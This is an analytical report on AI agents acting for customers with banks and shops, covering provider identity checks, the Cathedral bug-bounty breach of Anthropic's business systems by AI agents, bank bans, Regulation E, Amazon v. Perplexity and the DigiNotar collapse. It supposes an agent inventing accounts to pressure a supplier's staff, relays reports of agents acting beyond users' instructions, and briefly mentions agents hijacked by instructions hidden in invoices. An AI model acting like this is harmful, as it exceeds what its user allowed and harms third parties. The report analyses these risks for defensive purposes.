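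A reseller sells other people the use of accounts that it controls. The provider sees a paying customer, perhaps one who has shown a passport, but the instructions come from a stranger. A security key doesn't prevent this, because it protects an account against thieves, and the reseller gives the stranger access willingly. The NCSC was describing hackers, but someone with stolen bank passwords would have the same reason to conceal their identity by using another person's account. If the bank relied on the provider's identification of the customer, it would attribute the fraud to the wrong person.

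Providers are trying to make resale harder. OpenAI bans it in Daybreak and limits each person to one verified account or organisation, so a reseller who wants many verified accounts needs many people's documents. In the Defense tier of its programme, Anthropic is phasing out API keys, which are strings of characters that work for anyone who has them. Members must stop using the keys by 15 December 2026, and until then each key expires after seven days. These measures raise the price of a resold account, but the bank can't use them to tell who typed a particular instruction.

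### Certifying one's own product

A provider that vouches for its own agents has a financial interest in doing so, because it earns money when websites accept them and loses customers when it turns people away. If it admits that its checks failed, banks might start refusing all of its agents, including those that did nothing wrong. The more banks rely on the provider, the more money it would lose by admitting a failure.

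The usual reply, that a provider also has a reputation to protect, is a good one when the bank can discover the truth for itself. If a provider's agents kept making fraudulent payments, customers would complain about the missing money, and banks would notice and stop accepting the payments. The reply is much weaker for facts that only the provider can see, such as whether it recorded an approval correctly or how an agent performed in unpublished tests. To check those facts, the bank would need access to the provider's records or an outside test of the kind that Hsu and colleagues rank highest.

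OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised for the error, and needed to tell only its own users. If banks had been relying on the same checks, OpenAI would also have had to tell every bank which of its statements about users to disregard, and the banks would have had to review any payments they had accepted because of those statements.

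Even an honest provider with accurate records can't promise that an agent will behave well. Suppose the customer told her agent to get a refund from the energy supplier, and the agent opened several accounts under invented names to put pressure on the supplier's staff. A credential naming the agent's model and operator would still be accurate. A signature could at most show the supplier that several seemingly unrelated account holders were using the same operator's software.

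### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in in under 12 hours through third-party software, which Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws.

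凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Washington Post's findings, reports that Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chat messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These contained business contact details and basic user account records, but no customers' conversations with its models, code for its AI systems or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic added that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day.

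The companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral sees it as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the findings were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he called this a difficult problem for companies generally.

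The account records are the most relevant part for a bank, because Anthropic would need records like these to identify its subscriber. To impersonate someone to the bank, an intruder who can read the records would still have to alter them, take over an account or use a signing key, and the news reports describe none of these. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence that someone could forge Anthropic's statements, but stronger evidence that a bank relying on an AI company also relies on that company's suppliers, which the bank did not choose and may not be able to name.

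### Who would have nobody to vouch for them

People fail identity checks for reasons unrelated to fraud. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user wrote on OpenAI's forum that Persona had confirmed their documents in August 2025 but OpenAI then refused access without explanation. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer described using a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese with an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and would not let the developer try again with a passport.

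These are one-sided accounts, but OpenAI's rules make such outcomes possible. Its staff can't override a verification result or give details of a decision, and only some users get the option to retry or appeal. Anthropic lets users attempt verification several times and then offers a help form. Banned users can file an appeal, which Anthropic's own safeguards team investigates.

Failing a provider's check currently has fairly small consequences. OpenAI lets people who fail its organisation check keep the access they already had, and anyone can still pay a heating bill without an agent. If banks accepted only agents with a provider's backing, failing the check would also stop a person from using an agent at her own bank. Even if the bank had known her for twenty years and had no doubts about her identity, it would have no part in her appeal to the provider.

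Providers also exclude whole groups for legal, commercial or security reasons. *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access for "higher-risk entities and jurisdictions" in July 2026. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

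In September 2025 Anthropic began restricting customers by ownership as well as location. It barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other regions it does not serve, wherever the subsidiary operates. A London firm majority-owned by a Chinese company could have a British bank account and a lawful bill to pay, but could not use a Claude agent to pay it. Anthropic may have good security reasons for refusing to sell to that firm, but they don't help the bank determine whether the firm may make the payment.

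Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on their own computer, so the model's maker may have no account record for the user, no copy of the agent's instructions and no way to stop it. A cloud company that hosts the model could supply some of this information, but only the customer can supply it when she runs the model on her laptop.

The NCSC names both open models and resold access among the tools that attackers use. If a bank admitted only agents from the large providers, it would turn away the customer with the laptop, while an attacker could get around the rule by buying access to somebody else's account.

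## Banks and Amazon refuse outside agents

A bank or shop can refuse an AI company's agents no matter how well the company vouches for them. In October 2026, several large North American banks refused to let outside agents move customers' money. By then, Amazon had been in court for almost a year with Perplexity, an AI start-up whose shopping agent did not identify itself.

### The bank restrictions of October 2026

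JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab said within one week that outside AI agents cannot move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (19 October 2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, a Meta agent that people use to shop and manage their finances, dozens of times a week.

Axios reported on 22 October that Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo were also trying to contain the risk (Mills, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, 2026). On 27 October, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) told customers that it would block personal AI agents from its online banking and other digital services (PYMNTS, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*, 2026).

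| Institution | What it did | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup | Barred outside agents from moving money | The banks |
| Bank of America | The same, while writing liability rules with agent developers | The bank for the bar, PYMNTS for the liability rules |
| Charles Schwab | The same, and blocks Muse dozens of times a week | Schwab for the bar, PYMNTS for the figure |
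| Morgan Stanley | Began blocking outside agents | Unnamed people who spoke to Mills |
| Wells Fargo | Tried to contain the risk in October, then changed its terms in November | Unnamed people for October, the bank for November |
| RBC | Blocked personal agents from online banking | The bank |

A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This is consistent with the report that the bank blocks agents, because a bank can block them before anything goes wrong. It also leaves open whether customers had been giving agents access. Most of the "unauthorized" access Mills describes breaks most banks' rules but isn't really hacking, because the customer willingly gave the agent her login.

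More alarmingly, Mills's unnamed sources claimed that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. This is weak evidence that agents are out of control, because a bank that can't see a customer's instructions has little basis for judging whether an agent departed from them. One bank executive admitted that banks struggle to tell whether a customer authorised an agent or the agent got in by itself.

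The banks gave security reasons for their restrictions. RBC cited fraud and harm to consumers, and a Chase spokesperson said customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. But banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away, because an agent that moved savings to whichever bank paid the most interest would take deposits from the customer's current bank. JPMorgan is also building its own service, Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing one called Charley. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several of the largest US banks tightened their terms while developing their own AI assistants.

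### Reading balances without moving money

Agents can still view accounts despite the restrictions. PYMNTS reports that the banks let authorised connectors read balances, and Mills found that most banks allow such read-only access or are moving towards it. Banks already provide it to budgeting software such as Quicken.

A connector of this kind typically uses a bank-issued token that lets the software read the customer's account but not make payments. The bank can tell the software's requests from hers, and can cancel the token without locking her out. If she gives an agent her password instead, the agent can do almost anything she can.

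An agent with read-only access could warn the customer that her £400 heating bill is more than four times the usual amount and check that she has enough money to pay it. She would have to make the payment herself. Read-only access protects her from an agent that pays the wrong company, but not from one that leaks her account details.

### Who bears the loss under Regulation E

Suppose an agent sends $400 from a US customer's account to the wrong company. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, largely determines whether she or the bank loses the money. The outcome depends mainly on whether the transfer was "unauthorized", meaning that someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and she received no benefit from it.

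If a thief steals her password and takes $400, she loses at most $50 and the bank bears the rest, provided she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, and more if she also fails to report the transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

If she gives her password to a friend who then takes $400, however, she bears the whole loss. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer "furnished" the access device to the person who made it, and the definition of an access device in Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) includes a username and password. Once she tells the bank that the friend no longer has permission, any further transfers he makes count as unauthorised.

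An agent with her password looks much like the friend, except that Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning an individual or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could decide that she furnished the password to the company that runs the agent, or that she made the transfer herself with a software tool, and she would probably lose the $400 in either case.

Her case would be stronger if an attacker had hijacked the agent by hiding instructions in an invoice. The attacker would be a person with no authority, and she would not have given him her password. The bank could answer that she gave it to the agent he hijacked. Regulation E has no specific provision for this situation.

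The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) raises the simpler problem of an agent that makes a mistake. If a customer gives an agent her debit card number and it buys 260 chicken nuggets, she has a weak claim under Regulation E. It would be odd to call the card stolen, since she supplied the number for shopping. The regulation also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, but the bank paid exactly what the agent requested. Card networks have their own, separate rules on disputed purchases.

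Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect such disputes to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Wells Fargo's new terms

Wells Fargo changed its online banking terms from 24 November 2026. Its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Customers who use such a tool also authorise the bank to share the information the tool needs. The bank keeps the right to restrict or block particular tools.

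Wells Fargo's agreement treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", and makes the use of any agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal estimates that the terms apply to about 70 million people. Citi, PNC and Citizens also make customers liable for what agents do with their accounts, according to a blog post, *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026).

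Wells Fargo already had similar terms for human delegates. Under the May agreement, a customer is responsible for all of her delegate's transactions, even those that she "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. But a human delegate enrols separately, with their own username and password. The bank offers tools to limit what delegates can do, and it can end a delegate's access without ending the customer's. If an agent logs in with the customer's own password, she takes on much the same responsibility without these controls.

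The new terms can't override Regulation E, because the statute behind it, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, doesn't let consumers waive the rights it gives them. If a transfer is unauthorised under the regulation, the customer should not have to pay for it, even if a clause in the terms deems it authorised. If she willingly gave the agent her password, she probably bears the loss even without the clause. The terms therefore matter most in unclear cases such as the hijacked agent, where a customer who reads them may think she has no claim and never file one. They also matter to businesses, which Regulation E doesn't protect. Faisal reports that the terms apply to business accounts too.

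Regulators are reportedly examining how banks assign liability for agents and whether they are treating customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026).

These terms determine whether the bank or its customer bears a loss, and they don't require the AI company to pay anything. If an AI company wrongly told Wells Fargo that a customer had approved a $400 payment, the bank's contract would put the loss on her. She would have to recover the money from the AI company herself, under whatever terms she accepted when she signed up for the agent.

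### Banks that admit agents, and talks about an official route

Some smaller banks do allow outside agents. Yang writes in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that a customer's choice of bank will greatly affect whether agents such as Muse or Instinct can manage her money. The article's subjects include Lead Bank, Increase Bank and Cross River Bank. A small bank has more to gain from agents than JPMorgan does, because it can attract customers whom the large banks turn away. If enough customers switched banks, the large banks would face pressure to relax their restrictions.

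The large banks are also preparing for agents. In September 2026, before the restrictions, Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for agentic commerce, meaning purchases by agents. Payment companies and financial start-ups were already going ahead with the technology (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*).

Meta's Muse may get an approved way into bank accounts. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that some of the banks that block agents are helping to design it. Mills also found that several executives want a compromise because they expect customers to keep using agents.

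Schwab refuses to let Meta's agent, Muse, move money. It can recognise Muse often enough to block it dozens of times a week, and Meta is a large company that a bank could easily find and sue. So knowing which company is behind an agent wasn't enough for Schwab to accept it.

Bank of America's work with developers on liability rules suggests that one obstacle is the lack of an agreement on who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Signing the agent's requests would not settle this, because a company can sign a request without promising to cover any loss. But liability is unlikely to be the only obstacle. Even if Meta offered to refund every mistaken payment, a bank might still worry about stolen passwords or losing deposits to a rival's product.

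### A shopping agent that did not identify itself

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A customer might ask the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. Judge Milan Smith explains in an appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Comet runs on the customer's computer, so Amazon's servers communicate with that computer and never directly with Perplexity's servers.

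Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the Comet browser's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon detect when a customer had switched on Comet's Assistant and block it. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the User-Agent string.

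Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing AI product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Amazon makes money when shoppers look at sponsored products, but an agent told to buy the cheapest kettle can ignore them. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025. On this view, a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would let a shop detect and block its competitors' agents.

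Amazon replied that the Assistant could harm its customers. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, and that several security researchers had confirmed the risks Perplexity posed. In a later filing, Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

The appeal judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity also said that it had dealt with the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully.

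Perplexity had good reason to fear a block, since Amazon had refused its products before Comet came out. But its argument would justify hiding any agent that a shop might refuse, including one that a fraudster uses to test stolen cards. A shop has to recognise agents before it can treat good ones differently from bad ones. A rule that agents must identify themselves would be fairer if it also limited a dominant shop's grounds for refusing them. The appeal court did not consider such a rule, because Amazon had brought its case under laws against hacking.

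### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would keep the Assistant out while the case continued. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

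On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data that its agents had collected, as Jones Day reports. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the injunction until it could decide the appeal.

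Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whether the user or Perplexity was visiting a page when the Assistant opened it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout, and argued that nobody would say Apple had accessed Amazon in that case. Amazon answered that Safari passively displays pages, whereas Perplexity's servers control what the Assistant does on them.

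Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a company that gathered people's social media contacts on one page, had messages sent through Facebook with its users' permission. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Like Power, Perplexity had its users' consent and had ignored the website's objections.

The Ninth Circuit nevertheless ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026 and cancelled the injunction. Smith, writing for three judges, noted that the earlier court had assumed that Power "accessed" Facebook and mostly discussed whether it had authorisation. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The judges regarded the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer accessed Amazon with its help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but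 that alone did not amount to entering Amazon's computers.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and under Amazon's interpretation a customer who asked an agent to buy something might be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation.

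Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continued because the appeal concerned only the temporary order. That month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, since the ruling depended on how Comet and Perplexity's servers divide the work. For now, no injunction keeps the Assistant out of Amazon's store.

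### What Amazon can still do

In the Perplexity decision, Smith wrote that the court was not establishing a new legal regime for agents, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as those on negligence. The judges also allowed for a different result if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore overstates the decision when it concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents.

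The decision may give less protection to agents that run on an AI company's own computers. When ChatGPT's cloud browser opens a page, servers that OpenAI owns or rents contact the website directly. A shop could argue that OpenAI has accessed the shop's computers in a way that Perplexity did not, and OpenAI's signature on the request would help prove it. The law might then discourage AI companies from signing requests, even though cloud agents' actions are the ones they can record and vouch for most fully. No court has yet ruled on this point in Amazon's case.

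The decision treats the customer as the one who visits Amazon, much as Wells Fargo's terms treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. This helps customers who want to choose their own software, but it could hurt them when the software makes a mistake. A bank might cite the decision to argue that a customer herself made a $400 transfer that her agent sent. That argument would be far from conclusive, because the judges were interpreting "access" in an anti-hacking law, not "unauthorized" in Regulation E.

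Smith noted in a footnote that the ruling also leaves Amazon free to regulate agents' access through its terms of service for shoppers. Amazon could forbid customers to use outside agents and close the accounts of those who do. A customer could then lose her order history and stored payment details even though it was Perplexity that decided not to identify the agent.

Amazon can still block agents by technical means. In September 2026, shortly after losing in the Ninth Circuit, it blocked Muse from its store. Even if Meta promised that every request from Muse was genuine and that a real customer had approved each purchase, Amazon could refuse. A small shop is in a weaker position, because customers who want to use an agent can easily shop elsewhere.

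## The break-in at DigiNotar, 2011

Large banks can refuse outside agents because they don't yet depend on them. The Dutch government was in a weaker position in 2011 because it relied on the certificate authority DigiNotar to vouch for many of its websites and computer systems. When an intruder broke into DigiNotar, the government could not immediately stop using the company's certificates.

### How a browser decides that a website is genuine

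When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser has to check that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, a file containing the website's name, a public key, an expiry date and a certificate authority's signature. The browser checks the signature and makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key.

The browser gets the authority's public key from a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or operating system. An authority on the list can also sign certificates for subordinate authorities, which then sign certificates for websites.

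In 2011 an authority on the list could generally vouch for any website. A Dutch authority could sign a certificate for a Brazilian bank that had never dealt with it, and browsers everywhere would accept the certificate. A break-in at any authority on the list could therefore harm the bank, even if the bank had bought its own certificate from the most careful one.

Browser makers adopted this system in the 1990s, when people wanted a safe way to pay by credit card online, according to PBS (2011). By 2011 people also relied on it to protect their e-mail and documents.

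### From a web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch security company Fox-IT. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved on to the office network, and on 1 July reached the servers that signed certificates.

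Those servers were in a room that staff could enter only with a hand scan and a PIN, but the intruder came in over the network. In the interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) found that one username and password opened all the signing servers. The password was weak, and the servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in separate hardware, and an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN to activate a key. Once a key was active, the signing server could use it automatically. The intruder could therefore use a key without copying it, by controlling a server while its key was active. DigiNotar had almost no records of when its staff had activated the keys.

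The intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July. Investigators identified 531, for names including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Microsoft's update service. There may have been more, because the logs were on the compromised servers and the intruder had tampered with them.

### Six weeks without a warning

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when an automatic test that compared certificates with the company's records started working again after a fault. It revoked 128 that day, 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. That left 199 of the 531 in circulation, including at least one that worked for Google addresses such as Gmail's. Yet DigiNotar's American parent, Vasco, later said that an outside audit had concluded at the time that no false certificates remained, according to eSecurity Planet's *Fraudulent SSL Cert for Google Revoked*.

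On 28 July DigiNotar found that someone in Iran had checked whether one of the false certificates was valid, but it still didn't alert browser makers or the Dutch government. In *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2011), a letter to parliament, ministers complained that the company never told the government about the break-in. They promised a law that would require companies to report such incidents. DigiNotar's staff seem to have believed they had contained the problem, so their silence may not have been a cover-up.

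To use the false Google certificate, the attacker also had to divert Google's visitors. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker did this by feeding false entries to the servers that translate website names into internet addresses. People in Iran who tried to visit Google then reached an imitation site, and their browsers accepted its certificate. The attacker could have captured their passwords and e-mail, and then used their Gmail accounts to reset their passwords on Facebook or Twitter.

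Revocation did not limit the damage as it should have. Browsers could check whether a certificate was still valid by sending its serial number to DigiNotar's server, but the server returned "good" for numbers it had no record of, as the technical standard prescribed. Between 30 July and 29 August it returned this response 654,313 times for the false Google certificate, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

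On 1 September DigiNotar took Fox-IT's advice and reversed the rule, so that its server returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from its records. Checking against a list of good certificates also stops those that an intruder made in secret, which a list of known bad ones would miss.

### How Chrome exposed the false certificate

Google had built an extra check, called certificate pinning, into its Chrome browser. For Google's own websites, Chrome accepted certificates only from particular authorities, and DigiNotar was not one of them. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart the next day, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

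Pinning worked because Google made both the website and the browser. The attack could have lasted much longer if the attacker had imitated a site without this protection. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also found 545 requests about eight other serial numbers, none of which they could match to a certificate. The requests may have come from tests, or from smaller attacks that nobody noticed.

Pinning is one way to limit what an authority may vouch for. In a comment under Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Daniel Veditz of Mozilla accepted that writing such rules into the browser worked, but objected that it "doesn't scale". The certificate format can also limit which names an authority may sign, for example to those ending in .nl. That limit would have prevented an intruder at DigiNotar from imitating Google, but not from imitating Dutch government websites. Certificate Transparency,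 a later system of public logs, instead makes false certificates easier to discover.

### The Dutch government's dependence on DigiNotar

Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list altogether. Earlier in 2011, the certificate authority Comodo had immediately reported a similar break-in, and Mozilla had blocked only the false certificates. It could not do this with DigiNotar because nobody knew how many false certificates existed. The removal harmed DigiNotar customers with genuine certificates, but Veditz argued that leaving DigiNotar on the list would have endangered many more people.

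At first, Mozilla made an exception for certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch government's PKIoverheid scheme. The government had asked for the exception and said the break-in had not affected these certificates. On 2 September, Fox-IT reported that the intruder had also compromised the server behind them. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exception.

That night the interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and was taking over its operations. Vasco had agreed to this by telephone. The government wanted to replace the certificates in an orderly way and to keep browser makers from rejecting certificates that other companies had issued under the same scheme.

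Citizens' logins, vehicle registration and the land registry all used DigiNotar's certificates. Tens of thousands of certificates were in use. Many identified one computer to another, and ministers feared that cutting them off suddenly would interrupt automatic exchanges of data.

Microsoft was meanwhile preparing a Windows update that would block every website with a DigiNotar certificate. The Dutch government could take control of DigiNotar in one night, but it could only ask Microsoft to wait. According to an official evaluation, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, Microsoft was reluctant because it feared that customers would lose confidence in it if competitors protected their users first. On Monday 5 September it agreed to delay the automatic update in the Netherlands for a week, "at the explicit request of the Dutch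 government" (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*). Dutch users could still install the update themselves.

The delay was a reasonable risk. Microsoft had already removed DigiNotar's two main root certificates for users of Windows Vista and later, and ministers had no evidence of attacks in the Netherlands. But users of Windows XP, and anyone who relied on the government certificates, had to wait longer for full protection.

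Replacing the certificates was hard even with the extra week. Dutch lawyers alone had about 13,000 to replace, and the government assembled seven teams of specialists to help municipalities. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, eight days before its government certificates were revoked. Most of its other public certificates lasted until 1 November, and the tax authority kept using some even after that. This dependence also hampered the investigation, because Fox-IT could not examine two systems that the tax and customs authority needed to keep running.

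The official evaluation concluded that the government's crisis organisation had worked effectively, but it did not examine the causes of the break-in. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, blames weak oversight, too little attention to security and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* adds that neither the takeover nor the negotiations with Microsoft had a proper legal basis. The government responded well, but it had to improvise a way to leave a supplier that its services depended on.

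### The arithmetic of concentration

Suppose that browsers accept 100 authorities and that each has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. The 1% is only an illustration. If the break-ins are independent, meaning that one makes another no more or less likely, the chance that all 100 authorities get through the year is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one break-in is therefore:

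1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A break-in at one authority exposes everyone if any authority can vouch for any website, but only that authority's customers if each can vouch only for its own. The table compares 100 authorities with five, assuming that the authorities in each row have equal numbers of customers.

| Authorities | Each may vouch for | Chance of at least one break-in a year | Share of customers one break-in exposes | Expected share exposed a year |
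|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Anyone | 63% | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | Anyone | 4.9% | 100% | 4.9% |
| 100 | Its own customers | 63% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | Its own customers | 4.9% | 20% | 1% |

If any authority can vouch for anyone, fewer authorities are safer because an intruder has fewer places to break in. Limiting each authority to its own customers reduces the expected loss further, and that loss is then the same whether there are five authorities or 100.

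With ten million customers, either of the limited arrangements exposes 100,000 people a year on average, but the worst case is much larger with five authorities than with 100. With 100, there is about one break-in a year, each exposing 100,000 people, while with five there is about one every 20 years, each exposing two million.

Helping two million people at once is probably more than 20 times as hard as helping 100,000, because they all need a new supplier at the same time and have fewer to choose from. If, for example, the harm from a break-in grows with the square of the share of customers exposed, five authorities would cause 20 times as much expected harm as 100 authorities with the same risk of a break-in. To make up for this, each of the five would need a yearly risk of 0.05% instead of 1%. A large company can afford better security than a small one, but reducing the risk that much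 would be difficult.

It is also doubtful that authorities fail independently. Fox-IT found a "signature" in a script at DigiNotar that investigators had also found after the Comodo break-in. In September 2011, someone claiming to be the intruder said they had broken into four more authorities. AI companies can share weaknesses too. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic would share any weakness in Persona if both use it to check passports.

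If each authority vouches only for its own customers and its own risk stays at 1% a year, shared weaknesses don't change the expected loss, but they do make the worst case more likely. If a single flaw compromised all five authorities together, the chance of exposing everyone in a given year would be 1%, compared with one in ten billion if break-ins were independent.

### What a stolen AI provider's key could do

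An AI provider that signs only its own agents' requests is more limited than DigiNotar was. Under Web Bot Auth, a bank looks up the key at the web address named in the request, so a thief with OpenAI's key could pose as OpenAI but not as Google. The five-authority arrangement with separate customers is therefore the closest match.

This limit restricts who can sign a statement, but not whom the statement can be about. If banks accepted a provider's word on who a customer was and what she had approved, the provider could vouch for anyone, as DigiNotar could. A thief with the provider's key could then forge an approval from any customer of those banks, even one who had never used an agent.

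The thief would also have an easier job than the attacker in Iran, who had to divert people's connections as well as obtain a false certificate. The thief could use a provider's key to send requests straight to the banks. But banks might discover a stolen key sooner than browser makers discovered the break-in at DigiNotar, because customers notice when £400 disappears from their accounts, whereas Gmail users usually can't tell that someone has copied their e-mail.

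But a provider could still know about a theft for weeks before the banks did, and might believe it had already solved the problem. Once they found out, banks that depended on the provider's agents would face the same choice as the Dutch government. They could cut off genuine customers or keep accepting requests that might come from the thief.

A bank can reduce this risk by accepting a provider's statements only about customers who have logged in at the bank and linked their accounts to that provider. A stolen key would then endanger only those customers, and the bank could cap their agents' spending. A benefits office receiving a first claim can't use this protection, because the claimant has no account there to link.

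## How browsers removed Symantec and Entrust

Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of learning that it had been hacked. Symantec was a far larger certificate authority, and Google didn't finish removing it from Chrome until October 2018, three years after Symantec's first improper certificates came to light. Browser makers moved slowly partly because so many websites depended on Symantec. If millions of customers relied on one AI company to vouch for their agents, banks would find that company similarly hard to drop.

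### Who can remove a certificate authority

A root programme is how a browser or operating-system maker decides which certificate authorities its software trusts. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft run the most important ones. To stay on their lists, an authority has to follow published rules, pass regular outside audits and report its own mistakes.

Many of the rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body in which authorities and browser makers vote. The rules cover, for example, how an authority must check that an applicant controls a website and how quickly it must revoke a faulty certificate. An authority that breaks a rule has to publish a report on what went wrong and how it will prevent a repeat. Anyone can then question the authority about it in Mozilla's public bug tracker.

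Browser makers, not the CA/Browser Forum, decide whether to expel a certificate authority, as DigiCert, itself an authority, explains to its customers. Chrome's policy is to keep an authority only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of trusting it. Browser makers can also impose milder penalties, such as accepting an authority's certificates only for certain domain names or for shorter periods.

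### Symantec's test certificates

In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec's staff had been issuing certificates to test their systems, some for other companies' websites.

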